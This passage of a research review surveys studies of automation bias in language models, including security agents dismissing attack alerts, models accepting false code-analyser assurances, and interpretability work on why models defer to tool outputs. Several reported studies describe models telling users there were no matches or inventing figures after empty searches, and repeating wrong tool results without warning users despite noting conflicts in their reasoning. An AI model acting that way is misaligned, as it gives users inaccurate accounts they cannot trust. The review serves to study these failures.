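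Here too, the model had some reason to prefer the text. It was right 83% of the time with the report alone and 67% with the image alone, so the report was more reliable when the two disagreed, provided it belonged to the right patient. The 18% figure therefore overstates how badly the model reasoned, but a model that gains nothing from looking at the X-ray can't serve as a check on the report.

A language model that agrees with every computer security alert may not be deferring to them. Chaughule and colleagues studied OCR-APT, a system in which a classifier picks out suspicious groups of events and a language model writes a report on each. Using Llama 8B as the language model, they gave it all 26 candidate groups, of which 18 were harmless, and it described every one as an attack. It did the same after they removed the wording about an alert and asked whether the events were malicious or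 benign. Apparently, the model could not tell harmless groups from malicious ones and would have called them all attacks even without an alert.

Other security agents have the reverse problem and dismiss many alerts that come from real attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent designs on 1,247 alerts from a recorded computer network, 225 of which came from real attacks. For each alert, the agent had to search the network's logs and either dismiss the alert or pass it to a human analyst. Depending on the design, the agents dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts.

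It was reasonable to doubt the alerts, since more than four in five were harmless. But some detection rules deserved much more trust than others. Two rules about failed requests to a web server produced 220 of the 225 alerts about real attacks and no false alarms, although the agents couldn't have known this in advance.

The agents deferred more to their own searches. When these returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. Alerts that leave few traces may be harder to judge, which would explain some of the errors. But the agents treated an empty result as if a second detector had cleared the alert, when it showed only that one search had found nothing.

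## Do models check a tool's alarms more than its reassurances?

When those security agents dismissed real attacks, it was often because a search had found nothing. Psychologists who study warning systems distinguish this kind of error from acting on a false alarm. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer separated two responses, *compliance* and *reliance*. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act while there is no alert. For example, a driver who brakes when a collision warning beeps is complying, and one who looks at a phone because the warning hasn't beeped is relying on it.

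*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance and missed failures reduce only reliance. In the experiment, 32 students steered with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, some had an aid that was always right, and the rest had one of two aids that were each wrong in 32 trials. One aid's errors were all false alarms, and the other's were all missed failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

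As expected, students whose aid missed failures steered worse, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge, but they responded to real alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid (0.37 seconds against 0.41). False alarms did more damage. Students whose aid gave false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to a real one, and they also steered worse while the aid was silent, although its silence was always correct. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may lower people's trust in the whole aid because they are so noticeable. Each group had only about eight students, and other experiments have had conflicting results on whether misses affect compliance.

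These students accepted 35% of the false alarms but only 5% of the wrong silences. Skitka's students, whose aid rarely missed anything, accepted its wrong silences far more often. People can evidently learn not to rely on an aid's silence if they know it often misses things. But they don't always adjust fully. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to invalid warnings throughout the experiment.

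### True and false notes about the same code

A language model that starts each case afresh can't learn from repeated false alarms to ignore a tool, but it might still treat the tool's alarms and reassurances differently. Liu and Gao tested this with PrimeVul, a public collection of functions (short sections of a program) from real software written in C and C++. Each function comes in two versions, one with a security flaw and one in which developers have fixed it. A model read one version at a time and answered VULNERABLE or SAFE. The main set had 187 pairs, and the whole study covered 916 pairs and eleven model configurations.

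Liu and Gao also wrote a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it. For each risky operation, such as reading an item from a list by its number, the analyser reports which conditions are certain to hold and which the function fails to guarantee. It might report that the number is never too large but warn that it could be negative.

The researchers then falsified some notes. On a vulnerable function, they replaced the concern about the missing check with an assurance that the check existed. One assurance cited line 12 as the check that a number was not negative, but line 12 only returned −1. On a repaired function, they warned that a check was missing when it was there. A model could detect either falsehood by reading the function. For comparison, the models also audited the same functions with true notes about the same operations.

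These are the results for the first four models, as percentages of functions judged correctly:

| Model | Vulnerable, true notes | Vulnerable, false assurance | Repaired, true notes | Repaired, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75 | 64 | 67 | 79 |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87 | 90 | 37 | 55 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97 | 83 | 29 | 32 |
| Qwen Plus | 88 | 87 | 31 | 39 |

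False assurances lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection of flaws by 11 percentage points. V4 Pro's larger drop is based on only 29 functions and could be due to chance. Liu and Gao later tested seven more models, and false assurances lowered detection significantly in four of them, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations, and they raised it in two.

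The false assurance replaced a correct warning in the true notes on a vulnerable function, so the 11-point drop includes the effect of losing that warning as well as the effect of the false statement. True notes about the relevant operations had raised DeepSeek Chat's detection rate by about 6 points compared with no notes, although that difference could also be chance. Losing the correct warning may therefore account for around half of the drop.

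The size of the effect also varied between sets of code. When Liu and Gao repeated the comparison on 300 new pairs, DeepSeek Chat lost 6 points, which was not statistically significant, and Qwen Plus, which had seemed unaffected before, lost 11 points.

### Measuring movement towards the false claim

Plain accuracy can hide deference in a model that flags nearly everything. If a model calls 95 of 100 repaired functions vulnerable, it is right about only five, so false alarms can cost it at most 5 points, even if it believes every one. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

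assurance shift = P(SAFE | false assurance) − P(SAFE | true notes)

alarm shift = P(VULNERABLE | false alarm) − P(VULNERABLE | true notes)

asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

Each P is the share of functions that receive the verdict before the bar when the model reads the notes named after the bar. The assurance shift uses vulnerable functions, and the alarm shift uses repaired ones. A shift of 0 means false notes had the same effect as true ones, and a negative shift means verdicts moved away from the false claim. The asymmetry is positive if false assurances move verdicts towards their claim more than false alarms do.

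Liu and Gao devised this measure after seeing results from the first four models, so they used the other seven to test it. They wrote down the hypothesis and planned analysis before running those seven models, but published them only after collecting the data. On average, false assurances moved verdicts towards SAFE by 0.11, and false alarms moved them away from VULNERABLE by 0.06. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval +0.10 to +0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models.

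The measure only partly solves the problem with accuracy. A model that already flags nearly every function can't flag many more in response to alarms, but it can clear many more in response to assurances, which could produce a positive asymmetry by itself. But that limit can't explain why false alarms made models flag fewer functions. DeepSeek Chat cleared 67% of repaired functions when it had true notes, so it could have flagged many more when given false alarms, but it flagged fewer.

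### Do models fail to look, or fail to find?

Both kinds of false note moved verdicts towards SAFE, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether models checked the alarms or just dismissed them. The models' written answers give some evidence of checking. DeepSeek Chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers after a false alarm and 28% after a false assurance. Models typically responded to an alarm by going to the operation in question, quoting the check and calling the note a false positive, but they more often repeated an assurance as fact and moved on. Liu and Gao's explanation is that models look for a check when told it is missing and stop looking when told it is present.

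But false assurances may simply be harder to refute. A model can refute a false alarm by finding the check that the tool reported missing, but to refute a false assurance it has to establish that no such check exists. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) deals with a similar difficulty in clinical notes. In one of its procedures, a model judge looked for individual missing facts and flagged only 45 of the 87 notes in which a panel had confirmed omissions.

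To separate these explanations, Liu and Gao asked DeepSeek Chat to check each claim against the code, without asking for a verdict on the function. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The model could refute most false assurances when asked to check them, which suggests that it often didn't check them during an ordinary audit.

Difficulty probably still explains some of the asymmetry. In 57 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, the model refuted every false claim attached to 48 of the repaired functions, but did so for only 36 of the vulnerable ones.

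In the same test, DeepSeek Chat also refuted 45% of the analyser's true concerns, but only 2% of its true assurances. It was therefore much better at telling true assurances from false ones than true concerns from false ones. Some of its success at rejecting false alarms probably came from a general readiness to dismiss concerns rather than from careful checking.

Some models did not fit the pattern. Qwen Plus disputed 45% of false assurances and 36% of false alarms. When it disputed an assurance, its verdict on the function was nearly always right (35 of 37). Kimi K2.6 disputed false assurances and false alarms at similar rates, and neither changed its verdicts much, perhaps because it called most functions vulnerable anyway.

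The medical pilot by Roy and colleagues gives little sign of an asymmetry. When a tool falsely denied a real finding, the four Claude models abandoned their correct answers in 87.5%, 50.0%, 16.7% and 16.7% of cases. The rates across all false tool findings were similar: 83.3%, 42.9%, 20.0% and 7.7%. But with at most 18 cases per model, the pilot could easily have missed a difference like the one in Liu and Gao's study.

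Liu and Gao mention two more possible explanations. Models trained to agree with their users may more readily accept statements that leave them less to do, and a prompt about security may make alarms more noticeable. The wording of the notes may also matter. According to the prompt, the analysis was exact for the function's own code but did not cover the code that calls the function. A model could therefore believe a concern and still answer SAFE, assuming that the calling code makes the check, but it would have no similar reason to answer against an assurance it believed.

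The performance of real analysers may also justify scepticism about alarms. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that analysers' flags were barely more likely than chance to mark insecure code in programs written by language models. The absence of a flag was also weak evidence that a program was secure. Even on tasks chosen because analysers flag their solutions, the analysers missed 6% to 20% of insecure programs.

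### When the tool reports nothing

Accepting a false assurance is strictly a commission error, but like an omission error, it results in a missed problem. In both cases, the model may have stopped looking because the tool reported no problem. The two errors are nearly the same for a classifier that labels every transaction, since "clear" is both an output and the absence of a flag. The distinction matters more for search engines and analysers, which usually give no assurance about anything they leave out.

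Liu and Gao's study offers some indirect evidence about the effect of silence. In one variant, they deleted all the assurances, so the notes on a vulnerable function listed the risky operation with neither the false guarantee nor the true concern. DeepSeek Chat did no better than when it read the false assurances, so silence may have been about as harmful as a false statement. However, deleting the assurances also lowered detection by 10 points when the notes were true, and that loss may have cancelled out a gain from removing the false ones.

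A preliminary test on 30 pairs points to the same conclusion. Without notes, the model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs. When it had to work through the analyser's true notes as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it called more functions safe after finishing the list. This looks like an omission error, though the model may instead have considered the right item and wrongly dismissed it. In the main study, overall accuracy did not change when the models received true notes about other parts of the function that did not mention the flaw. But those notes raised other concerns, which may have made the models less ready to call functions safe.

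In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured what models tell users when a real tool wrongly returns nothing. They connected twelve models to commercial databases. One people-search service found 28,417 people when the job level was "vp", but returned no results and no error message when it was "vice_president". In the main test, the models had to filter by department, and the documentation gave only one example of an accepted term. The models guessed reasonable terms, but their searches returned nothing.

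In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the models wrongly told the user there were no matches 41% of the time, and 28% of the time they did so without hedging. They invented a figure in another 12%. They tried a different term in 11 runs but never found one that worked. When the search returned real records, the models did not claim there were none, so the empty results evidently caused these errors.

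The models could not know the accepted terms, but they had some reason to doubt the result. For example, most people know that American companies employ engineers, and repeating a search without the filter would have shown that the database was not empty. Most answers included a hedge, so Li and colleagues reject the stronger claim that models blindly report such results as fact.

A model may also give reassurance when nobody has checked for alarms. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) found that an assistant without access to official weather alerts described conditions as calm or free of threat in 37.7% of the cases where an alert was in force. When it had the alert data, it never did so in two sets of 66 and 69 responses. This isn't automation bias, because no tool had misled the assistant, but the user gets the same false reassurance. The paper recommends that assistants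 distinguish "no alert found" from "alerts not checked".

The designs of two other projects could isolate the effect of silence. *GroundEval* (2026) asks agents questions such as whether anyone wrote a report after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" must also have searched the places where the report should have been. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) gives model judges X-ray records in which some findings are left out, marked "not assessed" or stated to be absent.

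Neither design quite repeats Skitka's comparison between people with an aid and people without one. The closest equivalent for a language model would use code with flaws that the model usually finds by itself. Researchers would give the model an analyser's accurate but incomplete list of the flaws, and count how many more of the unlisted flaws it missed than when it had no list.

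## Do models trust tools more than other text?

Most experiments so far show that models accept wrong tool outputs, but they don't show whether the same models would have accepted the same claims from another source. Suppose a model reviewing a payment would approve it on its own, but labels it fraudulent after reading a classifier's score of 0.9. The model might have changed its verdict just as readily if its user had typed "I think this is fraud", or if it had read the same claim in an unsigned note in the case file.

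Agreeing with the clerk would be *sycophancy*. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) reports that researchers usually define this as aligning an answer with what the user believes or seems to believe, even when the belief is illogical or false. Agreeing with the unsigned note would be *acceptance of context*, which means that the model gives text in its context more weight than what it learned in training, whoever wrote the text. *Automation bias* in a narrow sense would mean that the model follows a claim more readily, and looks for other evidence less, because an automated system produced the claim.

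Researchers who study people rarely limit automation bias to this narrow sense. Skitka, for example, did not test whether students would have obeyed a person's wrong instructions as often as they obeyed the aid's. The user of a language model also gets the same wrong answer whatever the cause. But the right remedy depends on the cause, because training a model to disagree with its users may not reduce its deference to a classifier.

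Models don't accept everything they read. In Liu and Gao's study, false alarms did not persuade models that repaired code was vulnerable, and Yang and colleagues' agents adopted only about one in eight of the unrelated search answers. It remains unclear how much the source of a claim matters when the claim is plausible.

### A made-up lookup task

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested this on Claude Opus 5. The model had to give the colour code (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) of an item with a meaningless identifier, or abstain if the conversation didn't contain enough information. In most trials, Bronder planted a wrong code somewhere in the conversation.

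In the first experiment, each conversation contained a tool result followed by a statement in one of the model's own earlier turns. When the tool result gave a wrong code for the item, the model adopted it in 14 of 24 trials. When the earlier statement gave the wrong code, the model adopted it in none of the 22 usable trials. The model also never guessed a code when neither message mentioned the item. Bronder repeated the main comparison four days later, and the model adopted the wrong code in 7 of 24 trials when it came from the tool result and 0 of 24 when it came from the statement. A gap that large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about one time in 200.

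The two messages differed in more than their source, so the model's apparent special trust in tools may have another explanation. The user's first message told the model to retrieve a particular record before continuing, and the tool result was that record. The earlier statement was a bare assertion that nobody had asked for. The model ignored it even when the code was correct, abstaining in all twelve of those trials.

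Bronder's last experiment treated plain text and tool output more equally. The first message announced two records, one from the tool and one written as ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. Both records then arrived in one message, with the same fields. In half of the trials, the tool's record named the item and the text record named a different one. In the other half, this was reversed. The model adopted the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from plain text.

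This result weakens the earlier ones because it shows that a model can adopt a claim that doesn't come from a tool. The deciding factor seems to have been whether the user had presented the record as part of the task. But the result doesn't refute the earlier ones. The difference between the original two messages appeared twice, and the last experiment used different instructions, so it didn't repeat the same comparison. Plain text had also already reached 100%, so the experiment could not have detected any extra influence from the tool.

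The rates deserve little weight because they changed with the code word and the format of the tool result. In the first experiment, the model adopted the tool's wrong code in all eight trials where that code was SABLE, but in only two of eight where it was AMBER. When the tool result had extra fields, including one that marked it "unchecked", the model gave the wrong code in 15 of 24 trials and accepted only 3 of 12 correct codes, down from 11 of 12.

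Nor do these figures measure over-reliance. The model had no evidence against the planted code, and a clerk who looks up a record and reads out the code on it has done the job properly. (In a separate run where the model could check codes independently, it never adopted a false one.)

### The same content from a tool, a user or a document

Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison on questions that models could often answer on their own. They showed six models the plausible wrong outputs from their main experiment in three ways: as the output of a tool call, as information from the user, and as *retrieved context*. Many question-answering systems use retrieved context, in which the software puts passages under a heading such as "Context" before the model starts its answer. The table shows how often the models adopted the wrong content.

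| Content | From a tool call | From the user | As retrieved context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Document summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
| Results of calculations | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

The source made almost no difference to how often models adopted summaries. Models adopted search results somewhat more often when they came as retrieved context than as tool output, the opposite of what one would expect if models gave tools special trust. Three of the six models accounted for most of this difference, which was largest for Gemma 4 31B, at 66.0% for tool output and 85.6% for retrieved context.

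Calculations are the exception. When a user supplied the wrong number, the models gave up only 0.2% of the answers they could get right alone, compared with 39.4% when the number came from the code executor. Neither sycophancy nor a general acceptance of context can explain why the models accepted the same number so much more often from the executor.

Some of the difference may be reasonable, since an executor is much less likely than a person to get a multiplication wrong. The models could also do most of the calculations themselves, so ignoring the user's number did little harm when it was right. Their accuracy was then about three percentage points lower than with a correct output from the executor. They couldn't read the documents, which may be why the source of a summary hardly mattered.

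Differences in the instructions may explain much of the rest. The prompt told models with the code executor to "use the tool to solve the problem" and told models without a tool to solve it themselves. Yang and colleagues used the no-tool prompt when they presented search results as user text or retrieved context. If they did the same for calculations, the models were following instructions both when they reported the executor's number and when they ignored the number the user gave.

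The models also had access to a tool in only one of the three conditions. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026), a security study, found that just making tools available changes how readily models act on the same text in a user's message. A fairer test would keep the tool available and the prompt the same in every condition, and change only the source of the wrong number. With search, access to the tool could instead make models less likely to accept a wrong result, because an agent that writes its own queries can search again when a result looks odd.

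### Users, experts and lookup tools

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) come closer to distinguishing between the explanations. They gave two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) multiple-choice exam questions that the models had answered correctly. They then added a claim that a particular wrong option was right, and varied its source. The claim was either the user's own belief or came from a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources, or a lookup tool that the model called.

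The models showed some sycophancy, following the user's belief more often than an unnamed third party's. But they followed experts and reference works far more often than the user, and the lookup tool was among the most persuasive sources. They also adopted an answer more often when the prompt said its source had a better record of accuracy. When the user and a more credible source endorsed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly switched to the source's.

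In one comparison, the user reported that the tool had returned the answer, and this was nearly as persuasive as a real tool call for most of the models. The format of a tool message therefore seems to matter less than the information that a lookup produced the answer. However, the tool was named "lookup_answer", and its description said that it looked up the answer to the current question. A model could reasonably take that for an answer key, which a person would probably also trust over a professor. The result shows that a credible tool is persuasive, but not that it is persuasive because it is automated.

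Shapira and colleagues also tested whether models agree with users to please them. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The models distinguished the two conditions, and used the difference correctly in another task where it affected their score. Yet the user's false belief swayed their answers by about the same amount in both conditions. This counts against the idea that the models adjust their answers according to who will see them. Training on users' approval could still have created the habit, since a habit can persist without the reward.

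A model that resists its user's claims may resist claims from any source. In a further test, half of the added claims were correct and would have fixed a mistake. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and a credible source's answer 27% of the time, while Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also rejected many corrections it should have accepted.

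The two kinds of deference also depend partly on the same parameters, at least in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Shapira and colleagues identified the 1,000 parameters in each model that contributed most to agreeing with users, and set them to zero. The models then agreed with users less, but they also became less responsive to experts, reference works and tools, including when these were right. Their performance on unrelated tasks barely changed. When the researchers selected 1,000 parameters using only claims from external sources, about a third were also in the set selected for user claims. Repeating the selection for user claims with new examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the sets for users and external sources are related but far from identical.

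Users can be more persuasive than tools about what to do next. *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* (Waqas, Golthi and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on tasks that required tool calls, and inserted wrong claims about which function to use. On average, the models called the wrong function in 36.3% of cases when the user recommended it confidently and 27.7% when the user sounded unsure. When the recommendation came as a policy note in a tool's output, the rate was 27.8%.

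These conditions did not match either, because the tool notes appeared only at steps where the agent could change files or records, and only if it had called the right function first, while the user's claims also appeared at other steps. Users are also entitled to tell an agent what to do, so some of this compliance is obedience rather than belief. They have no such authority over facts, such as the answer to an exam question.

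Sycophancy can lead a model to disregard correct tool output. In a task from *KC-Bench* (2026), a database returned two contact numbers for an account, one of them marked "Not in Use". Some models, including GPT-5.1, first recognised that this number had expired, but used it in a later step after a simulated user kept insisting on it. A test that counted only wrong final actions would not show that the tool had been right.

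### Algorithms compared with human experts

None of these studies isolates the effect of automation, because a search engine and a user differ in many ways besides whether one is a machine. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, gave models a choice between a human and an algorithm doing the same job. In mid-2024, they asked eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they would trust each with 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or recommending music. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

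The models' bets, in contrast, favored the algorithm. For six of the tasks, the researchers showed the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes, and told them to bet $100 on which would get the next one right. One of the two was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm was the better predictor in half of the trials, so a model that always chose well would have bet on it half the time. The models bet on it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether offenders would reoffend.

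When the human was the better predictor, the smaller model from each family still bet on the algorithm an estimated 68% of the time, compared with about 26% for the larger models. In a control experiment with two algorithms, labelled A and B, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the bias.

This bias is the opposite of algorithm aversion in people. It also differs slightly from automation bias, because the models had no forecast of their own to give up. The smaller models may also have been bad at tallying ten rows of predictions. A model that can't work out which forecaster did better might default to the algorithm because algorithms are generally considered good at forecasting. That would be a sensible guess if there were no track record, but it is a mistake when one is available.

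Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and most of the contradiction disappeared. Average ratings for humans and algorithms were about equal, except that GPT-5 rated algorithms slightly higher. All six models rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance.

Their bets were also much better. By the new estimates, the smaller models chose correctly about 93% of the time when the human was better and 98% when the algorithm was. The remaining preference for algorithms was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). If anything, the newer models favoured algorithms more in their ratings than in their bets. A strong bias towards algorithms may therefore have been a weakness of 2024 models, at least when the track record is short and clearly visible.

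### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would have to combine parts of these designs. In the fraud example, researchers could start with honest payments that the model almost always clears when it works alone, and add the same wrong verdict, "fraudulent", to each case. The verdict would come from the user, a human analyst, a classifier, or an unsigned line in the file. The prompt would give the first three sources the same past accuracy, say 80%, and the instructions and available tools would be the same in every case.

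The analyst's verdict and the classifier's should both arrive through the same tool call, in records that differ only in a field naming the author. Their position and format would then be identical. Bronder could not swap the order of tool results and ordinary text, because Anthropic's interface requires a tool result to come before any ordinary text in the same message.

If the model mostly makes its own judgment but defers to the user, the cause is sycophancy. If it follows all four sources about equally, including the unsigned line, it is accepting whatever is in its context. If it follows the classifier more than the analyst, that would be automation bias in the narrow sense, since only the label would differ. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made much the same comparison with people and found no difference. More than one of these effects could occur at once, and the experiment would show how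 large each one is.

Researchers would also need to include correct verdicts, because a model like Opus 5 might resist all four sources without becoming more accurate. They should also record what the model looks up before it decides. Suppose it opens the payment's history in 90% of cases after reading the analyst's verdict, but in only 60% after reading the classifier's. It would then be replacing its own search with the classifier's output, even if its final verdicts were equally accurate either way.

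## Why do models defer?

Before a language model answers, it gives some answers a higher probability than others. In open models, researchers can measure these probabilities before and after a tool output enters the context. Kawada and Kellis did this and found that a short formula describes the change fairly well.

### A formula for deference

final probability ∝ (prior probability)^*w* × boost

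The prior probability is the probability the model gives an answer before it receives the tool output. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", because the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. The boost multiplies only the probability of the answer the tool proposed. The weight *w* sets how much the prior probabilities count. Under Bayes' rule the weight is 1, and all the model's information about the tool goes into the boost. A weight below 1 flattens the prior probabilities, as if the model had been less sure, and a weight of 0 removes their effect.

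Suppose a model calculating 4 × 28 + 15 gives the correct answer, 127, a probability of 0.90 and gives 137 a probability of 0.02. A faulty calculator then returns 137, which multiplies the odds of 137 against 127 by e², or about 7.4. If the model gives its own estimate a weight of *w*, the odds become (0.02/0.90)^*w* × 7.4. With a weight of 1, the odds are 0.16 and the model keeps 127. With a weight of 0.4, they are 1.6 and it switches to 137. The calculator's effect is the same in both cases, so the model switches only because it discounts its own estimate.

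On multi-step arithmetic, the weight on a model's earlier view was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models that Kawada and Kellis measured. In every model, the weight was lower when the number came from a tool (0.00 to 0.44) than when it came from a user (0.30 to 0.85). Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, had a weight of 0.60 for users and 0.00 for tools, so its earlier view did not make it any less likely to replace a right answer with a tool's wrong one.

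A weight below 1 can be reasonable, because language models' probabilities are often too extreme and flattening them is a standard correction. But the same correction should apply whether a tool or a user supplied the number, so overconfidence can't explain why the weights differ between the two.

The measured boosts were much larger than the one in the example, ranging from about e⁷ (1,100) to e³⁶. A large boost can be reasonable. If a calculator is right 99% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over 1,000 wrong numbers, it is 99,000 times as likely to return 137 when 137 is right as when 127 is right, so Bayes' rule gives a boost of 99,000. But no calculator's record could justify a boost of e³⁶.

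With boosts this large, the weight matters mainly when the model is very sure. If the boost is 1,100, a model with a weight of 1 keeps its own answer when that answer was initially more than 1,100 times as probable as the tool's, while a model with a weight of 0.4 needs a ratio of more than 40 million.

When an agent reads several outputs, the formula applies the weight once for each, so with a weight of 0.4, the model's original view counts for only 0.16 after two. In tests with two messages, the second changed the view that the first had produced, as the formula predicts, and later messages counted for more. Most models discounted their original view somewhat less than predicted, and they largely ignored exact repeats.

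### Checking an answer and using it

The formula describes how far an answer moves, but not why the model fails to catch the error. Kawada and Kellis used logic puzzles to test whether models are unable to catch it. Each puzzle lists conditions on a set of true-or-false variables, and solving it means finding values that satisfy every condition. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking a proposed set takes only one pass through the list.

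Researchers gave twelve models puzzles to solve, along with proposed solutions that broke at least one of the puzzle's conditions. The models adopted 93% to 100% of these proposals. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the same models whether the same proposals were valid and let them work through the answer. Eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90%. When solving the puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of even the proposals they rejected in these checks. Qwen3 32B, for example, adopted every faulty proposal although it rejected all of them when asked to check them.

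The checkers saw only faulty proposals, so a model that rejected everything would have looked perfect. But when asked about single conditions, some satisfied and some broken, eleven models scored between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of them could evidently do at least part of the check.

The solver never saw the checker's verdict and probably seldom reached one of its own, so the result should not be read as models overruling their own verdicts. In similar tests on physics and molecular biology, ten of the twelve models typically wrote no more than 33 tokens (words or fragments of words) before answering, although the limit was 4,096. Gemma 4 31B typically wrote more. It adopted 45% of wrong answers in the one-third of its attempts where it wrote the least working, 21% in the one-third where it wrote the most, and 93% when it had to answer at once.

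Liu and Gao found that DeepSeek Chat could refute most false assurances about code when asked to check them, but often didn't check them during an ordinary audit. The difficulty of the check also seems to matter. In the biology task with the easiest check, which compares two strands of DNA letter by letter, models were less likely to use an answer they could correctly reject.

Some models also had no better answer to give. Ministral 3B solved only 2.6% of the logic puzzles unaided, so rejecting a proposal would usually have left it without a correct answer. That is a poor reason to present a faulty proposal as a solution, but deferring in this situation is different from giving up a correct answer.

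### Doubts that don't reach the answer

Reasoning traces are better evidence of a model expressing doubt about a tool's output and then repeating it anyway, because both occur in the same run. Yang and colleagues took runs in which six models had repeated a wrong tool output and searched the reasoning before the final answer for any mention of a conflict.

In these runs with the code executor, the two Qwen3 reasoning models mentioned a conflict 87.9% and 96.0% of the time but still reported the executor's number. They had written down the right value in 73.0% and 64.2% of the runs, so they often deferred even after doing the arithmetic correctly. With the search engine, they mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of the runs and the right answer in 17.6% and 28.5%.

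These percentages cover only the runs in which doubt did not change the answer. The larger Qwen3 model adopted 19.2% of the executor's wrong results, so noticing a conflict may have helped it reject the wrong result in many of the other runs. The percentages of runs in which the reasoning noted a conflict were much lower for GPT-5.4 mini and nano, between 4.1% and 14.6%, but OpenAI supplies only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may omit these remarks.

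Agents' behaviour also suggests that they detect something wrong. Nearly every model called the code executor more often when its results were wrong than when they were right. Yet only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a wrong output warned the user, or 1.5% without Muse Glimmer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 62.8% of its available reasoning summaries for search, but it warned the user in none of those cases. Muse Glimmer warned the user in about half of the searches that misled it, so the task did allow warnings.

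A model may omit the warning because the tool has made it more confident. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that web search makes agents severely overconfident, whereas code interpreters can bring their confidence closer to their real accuracy. This finding might help explain why models gave no warning after searches, but not why the Qwen3 models gave none after writing the right number a few lines earlier. The instruction to use the executor may have mattered more in their case.

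Yang and colleagues also looked inside three models for signs that they had detected wrong results from the code executor. They trained *probes*, which are simple classifiers, on each model's internal activity just after the executor's first result. Given one wrong result and one right one, the probes ranked the pair correctly at least 99% of the time.

This doesn't show that the models detected which results were wrong. Half of the wrong results had the wrong sign, and multiplying a whole number by 1.15 usually gives a decimal. A probe could use these clues even if the network never compared the result with the right answer. Information that a probe can find may also have no effect on what the model writes.

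### Tracing a wrong number through a model

To find out which internal activity affects a model's answer, researchers have to change that activity and see whether the answer changes. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates the activity at every position in the text. Kawada and Kellis ran the same problem with different numbers from the tool, then copied activity from one run into another, one layer at a time.

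In Llama 3.1 8B, activity at the position of the tool's number controlled the answer in the early layers, while activity at the position where the model was about to write controlled it in the later layers. The shift came at about layer 25 of 32, and in Qwen3 8B at about layer 29 of 36. The tool's number therefore begins to determine the answer late, after most of the network's processing.

Llama defers to a proposed number mainly because its support for that number rises. This rise was about nine times as large as the fall in support for the right answer, so the right answer often remains available. Llama also doesn't just copy the nearest number, since its acceptance rate fell from 85.7% to 33.1% when the same number appeared in the same place but was attributed to a different problem. In Qwen, support for the number rose more when it was attributed to a different problem than when it was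 proposed as the answer.

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B differ in whether a simple check affects their answers. The last digit of 4 × 28 + 15 must be 7, since 4 × 8 ends in 2 and 2 + 5 is 7. This rules out 138 but not 137, though both are wrong. Probes could distinguish wrong numbers that pass this check from wrong numbers that fail it in both models, slightly better in Llama. Pushing the models' activity in the direction that separates the two kinds raised Gemma's acceptance of the proposed numbers from 37% to 53%, but hardly changed Llama's at any layer.

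Llama therefore contains information about the check but, unlike Gemma, doesn't use it. This is strong evidence that deference doesn't always come from missing information, although it concerns two small models and one kind of arithmetic check. It is also a reason to be cautious about the probes of Yang and colleagues, which might have found something that the models don't use.

A model's comments after it answers can be misleading too. Before it answered, Llama called the proposed number correct in 58 of 60 problems. The researchers then altered its activity so that it stopped giving that number, and when they asked again, it called the number incorrect in all 60. This resembles the pilots who "remembered" signs of a fire that had never appeared, since the judgment matched a decision already made. But the model's new answer was still in its context, and calling a different number correct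 would have contradicted it.

### Code in place of an argument

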